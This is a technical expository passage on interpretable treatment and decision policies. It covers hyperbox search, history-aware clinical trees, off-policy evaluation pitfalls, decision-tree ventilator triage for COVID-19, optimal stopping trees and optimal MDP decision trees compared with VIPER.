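Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, learn treatment rules that are much closer to a decision set. Each rule is a box that sets a range for each of several features, such as an age of 20 to 60 and a weight of 50 to 80 kg. A patient who falls inside at least one box gets one treatment, and everybody else gets the other. The boxes may overlap, but like the lava rules they can't conflict, because they all assign the same treatment. The policy therefore needs a default but no tie-breaker, though this depends on having only two treatments.

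The example with real data comes from a trial that randomly assigned HIV patients to different drugs. It uses the 1,056 patients who received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with zalcitabine. The learned policy gives both drugs to patients who fall inside any of five boxes, each defined by five to seven conditions. The first box covers patients aged 13 to 62 who weigh 47.8 to 87.09 kg, have a CD4 count of 122 to 411 and meet two more conditions.

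Limits like 87.09 kg have no medical meaning. The algorithm fits each box tightly around a group of patients in the data, so every limit is some patient's measurement. For example, a 30-year-old who weighs 60 kg, has a CD8 count of 500 and functions normally in daily life gets both drugs at a CD4 count of 400, only one at 420, and both again at 460. This reversal is most likely due to chance. Hyperbox search allows such reversals, while Garcia and colleagues' monotone policies rule them out.

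In return, boxes can approximate any measurable policy, much as pixels can approximate any curve. Measurable policies include any that a clinic could plausibly use. Tschernutter and colleagues prove that for any tolerance ε and any probability below 1, with enough patients and enough boxes, some box policy differs from the optimal one by less than ε with at least that probability.

The performance lost by using an interpretable policy therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of boxes grows. But people can only read a few boxes, and the theorem doesn't specify how many a given problem needs. Tschernutter and colleagues acknowledge that trees have the same property, but argue that boxes are more compact, since a tree equivalent to five boxes over 12 features could need a depth of 120. Their printed policy ignores many of the features, so an equivalent tree would need at most 53 tests on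 any path, which is still far too many to follow comfortably.

### How hyperbox search finds its boxes

With n patients there are up to 2ⁿ possible boxes, too many to list even for a small trial. The algorithm starts with a handful and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy from the boxes collected so far, allowing fractions of a box.
2. Search all the missing boxes for one that would improve this policy.
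3. If there is one, add it and start again. If there is none, the current answer is the best for all possible boxes, including those that the algorithm never wrote down.

The solution may still include half a box, which makes no sense as a rule. The algorithm then splits the problem into two subproblems, one that includes the box and one that excludes it. It drops a subproblem once even its fractional solution is worse than a complete policy already found. This search can find rules that cover few patients, which the method of Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec can miss because it chooses from a pool of frequent combinations.

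If the search runs to completion, it is guaranteed to find the policy with the best estimated value for the given number of boxes. Tschernutter and colleagues stopped it after 50 rounds of splitting, so their reported policies lack that guarantee. They say the method is practical for up to about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 features.

To measure the loss, they simulated patients for whom the best treatment was known. Each patient had four features between −1 and 1, and the best treatment depended on the sign of their product. They trained on 250 patients and calculated the regret, the average loss per patient compared with the best possible policy. Hyperbox search had a lower regret than a decision list, a decision tree and a linear score, and with more boxes it matched a neural network.

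The task suits boxes unusually well because eight of them describe the best policy exactly. A tree of depth 4 could describe it too, so the tree's loss is a training gap. The tree-learning algorithm probably failed because it picks one split at a time, and no first split helps when the answer depends on all four features. The decision list was limited by its rules, which could test at most two features, and any such rule is wrong for half the patients it covers. When Tschernutter and colleagues made the answer depend on only two features, the decision list beat hyperbox search.

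They also asked ten practitioners, mostly doctors, to rate the HIV policy from 0 (black box) to 10 (fully transparent). Nine rated it above 5, and nine said they would consider using its recommendations. Participants rated a linear score and a decision tree about the same, with a slight preference for the tree. They had read in the questionnaire that these two older methods lacked guarantees of accuracy, which may have raised the new method's ratings. Participants did not have to work out a treatment from the rules, so the study measured their opinions rather than their understanding, which the Stanford study of decision sets did test.

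### Patients who come back

The asthma list and the hyperbox policy each make one decision per patient. But an asthma patient who keeps having attacks goes back to the doctor, and the next prescription depends on which treatments the patient has already tried. A policy for repeated decisions therefore needs some summary of the patient's history.

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses simulated patients whose doctor treats anyone with a positive test at any of the last three visits. Two patients can both test negative today when only one of them needs treatment, and a tree that uses only today's results can't tell them apart.

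POETREE learns a decision tree that carries information from one visit to the next. Each leaf contains the probabilities of the doctor's possible actions, a forecast of the patient's next measurements, and a short list of numbers that summarizes the history. At the next visit, the same tree takes these numbers as input along with the new measurements. Training starts with a single split and adds another only if it improves performance on patients set aside for validation.

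The tree's splits are soft, meaning a patient goes left or right with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of all the inputs. To make the tree readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight at each split, so readers see a simplified version of the model. The numbers that summarize the patient's history also have no clinical names.

They tested the method on two sets of real records. One task was to predict whether doctors would order a brain scan for each of 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the other was to predict antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients. The AUC figures use the same scale as earlier, where guessing gives 50.

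| Model | AUC, brain scans | AUC, antibiotics | Clinicians' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POETREE | 62 | 68 | 8.3 |
| Decision tree without history | 53 | 50 | 9.3 |
| Recurrent neural network | 59 | 67 | 0.3 |

Including the history made a large difference, and five British clinicians found the resulting tree only slightly harder to understand than the ordinary one. The readable model also did at least as well as the neural network, but a score of 62 is not much better than guessing. Pace and colleagues flag 8.4% of visits as anomalous because the tree gave at least a 90% probability to a scan that the doctor didn't order. Some of those anomalies are probably the model's mistakes, given how weak it is.

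POETREE describes what doctors do and doesn't use outcomes at all, so it would copy their bad habits along with their good ones.

A hand-designed summary of a patient's history may be enough for a simple model. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of predicting doctors' choices in Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and a chronic lung disease. Simple models did much worse when they ignored history, but they became competitive with black-box models after the researchers added a few easily understood items, such as the last treatment, the highest disease score so far and whether the patient had ever had cancer.

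### Doing what most doctors do

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, turn such a model of doctors into a new policy. They fit decision trees that estimate how often doctors choose each treatment in each group of patients. The simplest policy always picks the group's most common treatment. If doctors give drug A to 60% of a group, drug B to 30% and drug C to 10%, everyone in that group gets A. A looser version keeps the two most common drugs, giving A to two-thirds of the group and B to one-third. Another version picks whichever of the few most common treatments has the best average outcome.

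The hope is that the majority of doctors is right more often than any single doctor. The policy would at least reduce arbitrary differences in how doctors treat patients, though it could never recommend a treatment that they rarely try.

A single tree for rheumatoid arthritis was needlessly complicated. Most patients stay on their current drug, so the tree branched first on the previous treatment and then repeated the same tests under each branch. Matsson and colleagues replaced it with three smaller trees that predict the first prescription, whether the patient later switches, and what they switch to. Together these trees predicted doctors' choices better than a recurrent neural network (AUC 94.9 against 91.8). For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the network was slightly better (88.1 against 86.8).

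### Why departures from past practice are hard to judge

To estimate how the new policies would perform, Matsson and colleagues used importance sampling, a common form of off-policy evaluation. It looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and counts them more heavily so that they stand in for everyone else. A patient's weight is the product, over all their decisions, of

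(probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment) / (probability that doctors choose it).

Few patients match a new policy at every decision, because the probabilities of matching at each step multiply. The sepsis data cover 24 hours in four-hour steps, so a typical patient has six decisions. If the new policy always picks a treatment that doctors choose 60% of the time, 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, of patients match it throughout, and each gets a weight of about 21. If it always picks a treatment that doctors choose only 10% of the time, one patient in a million matches.

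A low effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), is a useful warning sign. Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine have weights of 1, it falls to 1.2, because that one patient has 91% of the total weight.

Matsson and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 50 random splits of the data. The table gives the average estimated value of each policy, with the average effective sample size in brackets. For arthritis, the reward is 10 minus the patient's next disease-activity score, and a score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. For sepsis, the reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

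| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (406) | 74.1 (64) |
| One of the three most common | −0.5 (639) | 75.1 (629) |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 (17) | 85.3 (7) |
| Deep Q-learning, a black box | 0.0 (5) | 89.3 (2) |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (1) | 97.9 (2) |
| Doctors | −1.1 (779) | 71.6 (2,297) |

Random treatment of sepsis has the highest estimated value, 97.9, but the estimate is unreliable because it depends on one or two patients. Most patients in the data survived, so those one or two usually did as well. A value of 97.9 would mean that 99% of patients survive, compared with 86% under their doctors. Deep Q-learning's estimate of 89.3 is no more reliable.

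In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) applies a standard remedy, giving every treatment at least a 1% chance, to an arthritis policy learned with another form of Q-learning. This raises the effective sample size from 3 to 5, out of 779 patients. Other methods use a model to predict the value of treatments that the records rarely contain. Their estimates are steadier but can be badly wrong if the model is wrong. Doubly robust estimates reduce both problems but remove neither, because no method can make up for the absence of patients treated as the policy recommends.

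These results also don't show how much interpretability reduces performance. The black-box policies might be much better or much worse than the common-treatment policies, and the records are not enough to determine which.

The common-treatment policies are based on data from far more patients, but their gains over doctors are still estimates. For sepsis, the policy that always picks the most common treatment scores 2.5 points higher than the doctors, or about one more survivor per 100 patients. The middle half of its results across the 50 splits ranges from 66.8 to 82.9, which easily includes the doctors' 71.6. For arthritis, the ranges are well apart, and the gain is a disease score 1.8 points lower.

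Even the arthritis gain could come from differences between patients. The most common decision is to stay on the current drug, and people tend to stay on drugs that work. The trees adjust for recorded disease activity, but patients in the same leaf can still differ in ways that their doctors could see but that aren't in the records. If so, the patients whose treatment matched the policy would have done better anyway. A trial that assigned the policy at random would fix this, but a larger sample wouldn't.

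Without a trial, doctors can still examine where a new policy departs from their own practice. Matsson describes a model that picks ten typical sepsis patients from the records and compares what doctors and a policy called the AI Clinician would do for each. At the start of treatment, every patient resembles one of two of these types. For one of the two, the AI Clinician is more aggressive than doctors in using drugs that raise blood pressure, and its estimated value is less certain than for the other type. A specialist can then question that specific decision, which an overall score would not show.

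## Ventilator triage by decision tree

In a severe epidemic, a hospital may not have enough ventilators for the patients who need them. New York State published guidelines for this situation in 2015. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues tested those guidelines on COVID-19 patients and learned better ones. They also worked out how the theory of MDPs changes when a policy must be a decision tree, and most of that theory also applies to decision sets.

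In spring 2020, many New York City hospitals nearly ran out of ventilators and seriously considered using the guidelines for allocating them, but there was little evidence on how the guidelines would perform, according to *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023). The guidelines rank patients by SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing (higher is worse). Staff assess each patient when the patient first needs a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours on it.

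Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues draw the three assessments as decision trees in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the slides of a talk on the study. In the first tree, patients who score above 11 get low priority, which means no ventilator. Those who score 9 to 11 get intermediate priority, those who score 2 to 8 get the highest, and those below 2 get low priority, presumably because they can manage without a ventilator. At 48 hours, patients keep their priority only if their score is 11 or less and has fallen since the last assessment. The 120-hour tree also splits on whether the score has fallen by more than 3 points.

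### Two kinds of patient in one leaf

Suppose one leaf of a tree contains two kinds of patient, A and B. In this invented example, action 1 has a penalty of 0 for A and 10 for B, while action 2 has a penalty of 4 for either. An unrestricted policy gives action 1 to A and action 2 to B, but the tree must assign the same action to both.

If 90% of the patients are As, action 1 costs 1 on average and action 2 costs 4, so the tree should use action 1. The unrestricted policy costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the price of interpretability is 0.6. If only half are As, action 1 costs 5 and action 2 still costs 4, so the tree should switch to action 2. The unrestricted policy now costs 2, so the price is 4 − 2 = 2. The price peaks at 2.4, when 40% of the patients are Bs and the two actions have the same average cost. It falls to zero when all the patients in the leaf are the same kind.

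The best tree and the performance lost by requiring a tree can therefore depend on the starting distribution. In the hypertension model of Garcia and colleagues, the performance loss did depend on it. The best triage tree for one hospital may be wrong for another that admits sicker patients, even if the disease takes the same course in both.

The best policy can also depend on history. An unrestricted policy for an MDP gains nothing from remembering the past, but when a tree puts different patients in the same leaf, their history can help tell them apart. If every A had a low SOFA score two days ago and every B had a high one, a policy that used the old score could treat both correctly, and the performance lost by using a tree would fall to zero. But people would then have to follow more than the current tree. New York's guidelines include a little history in readable form by having clinicians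 check whether the score has fallen.

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for any given sequence of trees, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every randomized one. If the policy uses action 1 with probability x in the half-and-half leaf, the average cost is 5x + 4(1 − x). This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end, here x = 0. The same is true of every other leaf while the rest of the policy stays fixed, so we can replace the random choices with deterministic ones, one at a time, without raising the cost.

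That argument works because each decision has its own tree, so a patient passes through any leaf at most once. If the same tree applies at every step, randomness can help. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives an example on a two-by-two grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. A tree without any tests has a single leaf. Starting from the top left, an agent that always goes right or always goes down gets stuck in a corner, while one that picks between the two at random reaches the goal in three steps on average. With one test, the agent can go right in the left column and down in the right column, which takes only two steps.

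### Why working backwards can fail

Bellman's recursion is the standard way to find an optimal policy. It starts with the last decision and works backwards, calculating the lowest expected cost from each state onwards:

Vₜ(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The recursion works because the best action in a state is the same however the patient got there. The best action for a leaf depends on the mix of patients in it, and that mix depends on earlier decisions, which a backward calculation has not made yet.

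Adding an earlier decision to the example shows the effect. Option X costs 2, and 90% of patients then become As. Option Y costs nothing, but only half become As.

| Earlier decision | Action in the leaf | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 for everyone | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| X | 2 for everyone | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Y | 1 for everyone | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Y | 2 for everyone | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| X | Best for each patient | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
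| Y | Best for each patient | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The best unrestricted policy starts with Y and has a total cost of 2. The best tree policy starts with X and has a total cost of 3. The tree policy must later give everyone in the leaf the same action, so an initial cost of 2 is worthwhile because it makes the group more uniform.

This is one reason fitting a tree to the unrestricted optimum can mislead. A tree that copies the optimal policy starts with Y, and its cost can then be no lower than 4. Aiming for agreement can also lead to the wrong action within a leaf. If 55% of the patients are As, action 1 agrees with the optimal policy more often than action 2, but its cost is 4.5 rather than 4. Vos and Verwer also attribute the weak results of imitation to a small tree's inability to represent a complex policy, and they optimize the tree's return directly instead.

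### Trees, lists and sets

These problems arise whenever a group of states has to share an action, so they affect decision lists and decision sets, not just trees. In a decision set, the states decided by each rule form a group, and the states left to the default form another. The default group may well be the most mixed, because its states share only the fact that no rule covers them. Much of a decision set's performance loss could therefore occur there.

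For decision sets, the argument against randomizing also requires that changing one group's action leave the groups unchanged. With the tie-breaker of Lakkaraju and colleagues, changing a rule's action also changes its F1 score. This can change which rule applies when several match a state, and therefore which states are in each group. Breaking ties by a fixed rule order avoids this.

Kohler and colleagues likewise hold that their results for trees extend to other readable policies, such as short programs.

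### Why the best tree is hard to find

Finding the best tree policy is NP-hard. If there is only one decision, and a wrong action has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, the problem is the same as finding the best classification tree, which is NP-hard. A sequence of decisions makes the search harder because, as *SPOT* (2025) also notes, the policy affects which states occur.

Ciocan and Mišić (2018), in *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*, show how much harder this makes even a small part of the problem. In optimal stopping, the only decision is when to stop. For example, a patient on a transplant list can accept the organ on offer or wait for the next one. Ciocan and Mišić fix every test in the tree and leave open only whether each leaf means "stop" or "go". Choosing these labels optimally is NP-hard, whereas labeling the leaves of a classification tree is trivial because each leaf gets the most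 common class among its examples.

Choosing the leaves in which to stop is difficult because one case can pass through several leaves but stop only once. Suppose one recorded path enters leaf P, where stopping gives a reward of 5, and then leaf Q, where it gives 8. Another path enters Q first, where stopping gives 1, and then P, where it gives 6. Stopping only in P gives a total of 5 + 6 = 11, and stopping only in Q gives 8 + 1 = 9. Each leaf seems a good place to stop when considered alone, but stopping in both gives only 5 + 1 = 6 because each path then stops at the first leaf it enters.

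Choosing "stop" or "go" for each leaf is manageable when the tree is small enough to read. Eight leaves allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and a computer can try them all on the recorded paths. Choosing the tests is the bigger obstacle. Ten measurements with 100 possible thresholds each give 1,000 possible tests, so a full tree of depth 3, which has seven tests, allows 10²¹ combinations. Ciocan and Mišić prove that choosing only the measurements, or only the thresholds, is also NP-hard.

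Reinforcement learning doesn't get around this easily. Kohler and colleagues study a method that turns tree learning into a task for an agent that can't see its own state. At each step, the agent either asks a question, such as whether it is in the left column, or makes a move. After a move, it forgets the answers and has to ask again. Its policy is then a tree, with the questions as tests and the moves as leaves. Because the agent can't see its state, the task is a partially observable MDP, and finding the best policy without memory for such a problem is NP-hard in general, even when all the probabilities and rewards are known.

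On the two-by-two grid, Kohler and colleagues set the reward for asking questions so that the best policy was the tree with one test. Q-learning found this tree in 3% of runs, compared with 50% for the best policy when the agent could see its square. In a broader set of runs, the algorithms most often produced a tree with no tests. The algorithms did not have this trouble on a small classification task, where the agent's actions don't affect what comes next.

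The one-test tree performs as well as any policy on this grid, so requiring an interpretable policy does not reduce performance here, and the entire loss comes from training. Kohler and colleagues recommend working on imitation learning, or on trees whose structure is fixed in advance, rather than on this method.

### A backward search with equal weights

Grand-Clément and colleagues look for good trees with an approximate version of Bellman's recursion:

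1. Start with the last decision and calculate the expected cost of each action in each state.
2. Fit a tree that makes the total cost low, giving every state equal weight.
3. Record the cost of using this tree in each state. Then go back one decision, add these later costs to the immediate ones, and fit the next tree.

The algorithm uses equal weights in place of the real mix of patients, which is still unknown at that point. In the example with X and Y, giving A and B equal weight makes action 2 look best. Every patient who reaches the leaf then costs 4, whichever option came first, so the algorithm chooses Y because it adds no cost. The resulting policy costs 4, compared with 3 for the best tree policy and 2 for the best unrestricted policy. Half of the loss therefore comes from restricting the policy to a tree (the price of interpretability), and the other half is a training gap.

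Rerunning the algorithm with the mix of patients that its own policy produces would not help here, because Y does produce equal numbers of As and Bs. To find the better policy, the algorithm would have to change both decisions at once.

The weights matter less if the patients in each leaf are similar, since the same action is then best for nearly all of them. The method is also practical because it fits only one tree per decision, or three in total for ventilators.

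### Results for 807 patients

The data come from 807 COVID-19 patients at Montefiore's hospitals in New York City between March and June 2020. They include each patient's age and other illnesses, along with a SOFA score updated every two hours. At the peak, 253 patients were on ventilators at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated how many patients would have died if the hospitals had had fewer ventilators. With 180, the results were:

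| Policy | Deaths | Excess deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 543 | 0 |
| Unrestricted policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |
| Learned tree policy, using SOFA scores | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

New York's guidelines barely improve on first come, first served, which needs no medical assessment. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that the guidelines predate COVID-19 and are not adapted to it. The learned trees reduce excess deaths by 22% compared with the guidelines and by 26% compared with first come, first served. The slides give both reductions as 25%.

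The unrestricted policy leads to 5.6 fewer deaths than the learned trees, which is about 1% of all deaths under the unrestricted policy but 22% of its excess deaths. Some of this gap may come from training rather than from the use of trees, because the backward algorithm doesn't guarantee the best trees. Choosing good rules matters more here than whether the policy is readable, since replacing New York's trees with the learned ones saves 8.8 lives, and giving up trees altogether saves only 5.6 more.

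The benefit must also depend on how severe the shortage is. With 253 ventilators every patient can have one, and with hardly any most patients go without under every policy, so good rules can save the most lives somewhere in between. The reduction at 180 ventilators is therefore not a reliable guide to other shortages. The learned guidelines also don't adapt to the number of ventilators available, and Grand-Clément and colleagues list adapting them as future work. A policy that did adapt might save more lives than the unrestricted policy in the table.

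Grand-Clément and colleagues also asked whether triage should take account of age, weight and other illnesses. They were concerned that this could further disadvantage groups that already face inequities, and found that rules based on SOFA scores alone were sufficient. Patients unlikely to benefit from a ventilator were easier to identify after 48 or 120 hours than at the start. The researchers therefore suggest relying more on reassessment and less on turning patients away at the first assessment. Staff and families could find this harder to accept, since it means taking a ventilator away from someone already on it.

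These figures come from a simulation based on one hospital group, and the death counts depend on assumptions about what would have happened to patients if staff had withdrawn their ventilators. Grand-Clément and colleagues leave testing the rules on other groups of patients to future work. Such tests would show whether the trees fit COVID-19 in general or just this group.

### When to exercise an option

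Ciocan and Mišić tested their trees on Bermudan options, financial contracts that the holder can exercise on any of several dates. Stopping means exercising the option and collecting the payoff. The state consists mainly of the prices of the underlying assets, but the tree can also split on the date, so the policy can change as the option nears expiry.

Their algorithm starts with a single leaf and repeatedly splits one leaf in two. It chooses each split by the average reward the whole policy would earn on a sample of price paths, and stops when no split raises that average enough. The sampled paths determine the mix of states in each leaf, so the algorithm doesn't need to assume equal weights. But it considers only one split at a time, so it can miss splits that help only in combination, as the tree learner probably did in Tschernutter and colleagues' simulation.

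On simulated prices and real S&P 500 data, the trees were very simple and earned more than two leading methods that don't produce readable policies. One of those methods uses regression to estimate the value of waiting. The other starts from an imaginary holder who can see future prices but is penalized for using them.

Both competing methods only approximate the optimal policy, so a direct search for a readable policy can perform better than they do, even though they place no limit on the policy's form. Ciocan and Mišić say that one would normally expect a readable policy to perform worse than the best available methods. In a separate problem with just one measurement, where they could calculate the optimum exactly, their trees were optimal or very close to it.

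They also prove that deep enough trees can come as close as desired to the optimal policy, much as Tschernutter and colleagues proved for boxes. A second theorem shows that, for all trees up to a fixed depth, the average reward on the sample gets as close as desired to the true expected reward as the number of paths grows. This can fail without a depth limit, because a tree with enough tests could pick out the best moment to stop on each recorded path, which no one could have known at the time. Limiting the depth therefore helps prevent overfitting and also makes the policy easier to read.

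Both the algorithm and the theorem need complete paths, which show what would have happened if the holder had waited. Complete paths are easy to get for options, because the share price can still be observed after the holder exercises the option, but medical records often end at the decision. Ciocan and Mišić suggest fitting a model to the incomplete records and simulating the missing part, though the learned policy then depends on how good the model is.

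## The best small trees on thirteen decision problems

The triage and option trees came from approximate searches, so some of their loss may have come from the search rather than from using a tree. Vos and Verwer can separate these two causes on small enough problems. Their method, Optimal MDP Decision Trees (OMDT), looks for the tree of a given depth with the highest return and can prove that no better one exists. They ran it on 13 problems with 16 to 2,424 states, including blackjack, tic-tac-toe and a traffic junction, and compared it with VIPER, which trains a tree to copy a stronger policy.

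### Counting visits

Bellman's recursion solves an MDP by calculating a value for each state. OMDT builds on another standard method, a linear program that counts visits. Its variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ. The program maximizes

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. Each state s adds one constraint,

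Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. The agent must leave a state as often as it starts there or arrives there.

This gives the same answer as before for the stroke example. If the doctor always prescribes the drug, the patient spends about 20.2 discounted years well (1/(1 − 0.97 × 0.98)) and about 3.1 after a stroke. The return is 20.2 × 0.98 + 3.1 × 0.7, or about 22.0.

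Visit counts suit trees because they give the mix of states in each leaf, which a backward calculation does not provide. The counts change with the policy, so the program can choose early and late decisions together.

### Forcing the policy to be a tree

With only these constraints, the program finds the unrestricted optimum. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables that describe a tree, and these rules:

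- Each test uses one measurement and one threshold.
- Each state goes left or right at a test according to its own measurements.
- Each leaf names one action.
- A state that reaches a leaf gets that leaf's action and no other.
- x(s, a) is zero unless the policy takes action a in state s.

The fourth rule is an "if-then" statement, which OMDT has to express as a linear inequality. In a tree of depth 3, a state reaches a given leaf if it turns the right way at three tests. Let π(s, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The constraint is

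(number of right turns) + (1 if the leaf names a, otherwise 0) − 3 ≤ π(s, a).

If the state makes all three turns and the leaf's action is a, the left side is 1, so π(s, a) must also be 1. Otherwise the left side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. The last rule becomes x(s, a) ≤ 100 × π(s, a) because, with γ = 0.99, no count can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

The program grows quickly with the number of states. A problem with 16 states needs 735 constraints and tic-tac-toe needs 218,175.

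### What the solver's bound proves

A solver for such programs first allows fractions, such as a tree that is half one test and half another. No real tree can have a higher return than the best fractional one, so that return is an upper bound. As the solver fixes more variables at 0 or 1, the bound falls and the solver finds better real trees. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when its return is within 0.01% of the bound.

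If time runs out first, the return of the best tree, J(π_R), still lies between the best return found and the bound. The return lost to interpretability, J(π\*) − J(π_R), therefore lies between J(π\*) minus the bound and J(π\*) minus the best return found.

A proof covers only deterministic trees of the chosen depth, for the given model and starting states.

### How VIPER weights its mistakes

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER as a variant of DAgger that concentrates on the states where a mistake could be expensive. It gives each state the weight

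w(s) = (return after the best action) − (return after the worst action),

assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. It then draws a new training set, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it. When the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a state in which the pole is about to fall gets a large weight, because a wrong push there loses all future reward.

In Atari Pong, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, and plain DAgger's had 7,967. Both are too large to read comfortably, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. An automatic checker then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test to the tree, and the checker proved that the new tree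 never loses.

The weights measure the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the student makes. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the expert walks left along a corridor and drops through a trapdoor just before the end for a reward of, say, 30. Walking right to the other end earns 29.5. A student that can only walk in one direction should go right, but it would then disagree with the expert almost everywhere. If it always went left, it would disagree only at the trapdoor.

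Bastani and colleagues prove that the right-going student scores better than the left-going one if each action is scored by its own cost. But VIPER's weights use the cost of the worst action, and trying to go down where there is no trapdoor ends the episode with no reward. The weights are therefore the same almost everywhere in the corridor, so a student trained on them would still go left and earn no reward.

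### Results at depth 3

Vos and Verwer limited the trees to a depth of 3, which allows seven tests and eight leaves. They gave each method up to two hours and averaged three runs. Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0 and the best unrestricted policy gets 1. VIPER copied an exactly optimal policy, so its lower scores can't be due to a poor teacher.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proved optimal |
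|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
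| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Traffic junction | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |

In the seven problems with a proof, the price of interpretability is at most 0.05, and in five of them it rounds to zero. In the inventory problem, a shop has 100 possible actions. A tree with eight leaves can use at most eight of them, but it loses no measurable performance. Vos and Verwer count eight problems as close to optimal, presumably these seven and the first system administrator problem, where the task is to decide which crashed computer to reboot.

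The proofs also show how much of VIPER's loss comes from using a small tree and how much is a training gap. On the 4×4 Frozen Lake, VIPER falls 0.33 short of the optimum, of which 0.04 comes from the tree's size and 0.29 is the training gap. On XOR, the whole loss of 0.66 is a training gap.

We can learn little about imitation from the XOR result, though. The agent sees a random point and must pick the action that matches its quadrant, and the next point is random whatever it does. Copying the expert should work well there, because mistakes don't lead to unfamiliar states. VIPER fails because it fits its trees one split at a time, and no first split helps, as with the simulated patients of Tschernutter and colleagues. A tree with two levels of tests can get a perfect score, but VIPER reaches only 0.90 with four.

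Vos and Verwer say that OMDT wins on 11 of the 13 problems, but three of those are ties. It is better on eight and worse on two.

### What the unproved rows leave open

Without a proof that a tree is the best of its size, its score gives only an upper bound on the performance lost by restricting the policy to a small tree. One tree scores 0.68 on the 12×12 Frozen Lake, so this loss is at most 0.32 there, but a better tree may exist. In tic-tac-toe, VIPER's tree gives a tighter bound than OMDT's. It scores 0.80, so the loss from the restriction is at most 0.20, and at least 0.37 of OMDT's loss is a training gap. A depth-3 tree can always repeat a depth-2 tree, but OMDT's tree scored 0.61 at depth 2 and only 0.43 at depth 3 because the search at depth 3 hadn't got far enough.

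The seven proved rows may also make small trees look better than they are. The solver can stop as soon as it finds a tree that matches the unrestricted optimum, because no tree can do better. Problems where a small tree loses no performance are therefore likely to be among the easiest to finish.

Results for shallower trees support this suspicion. With a single test, the solver finished all 13 problems, and the performance loss ranged from 0.01 for inventory management to 1.36 for the tiger problem, whose best one-test tree does worse than acting at random. With two levels of tests, it finished ten, and the loss was still 0.63 for the tree-shaped computer network, 0.66 for the 12×12 Frozen Lake and 0.94 for 3D navigation. Adding a third level, which increases the number of tests from three to seven, raises the 3D navigation score from 0.06 to 1.00 and eliminates the loss.

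### Copying moves that the student never needs

In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so an agent that tries to go up is equally likely to go left, up or right.

On the 12×12 map, the optimal policy often crosses the right-hand side of the lake. VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy the moves there, but it can't copy the rest of the route, so its agent never reaches that side. The agent goes to the left-hand side instead, where the tree has too few leaves left to avoid the holes. OMDT's tree uses its leaves on the squares that its own agent visits.

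DAgger's loop should help with this, because it collects advice in the states that the student reaches. The benefit is probably limited, though, because VIPER always keeps its first batch of records, which comes from the expert's own runs, and because the advice is always the expert's next move, which may be good only for an agent that can also make the moves after it.

A larger tree doesn't necessarily fix the problem. VIPER's score on this map falls from 0.30 at depth 2 to 0.19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's rises from 0.34 at depth 2 to 0.68 at depth 3 and 0.81 at depth 4.

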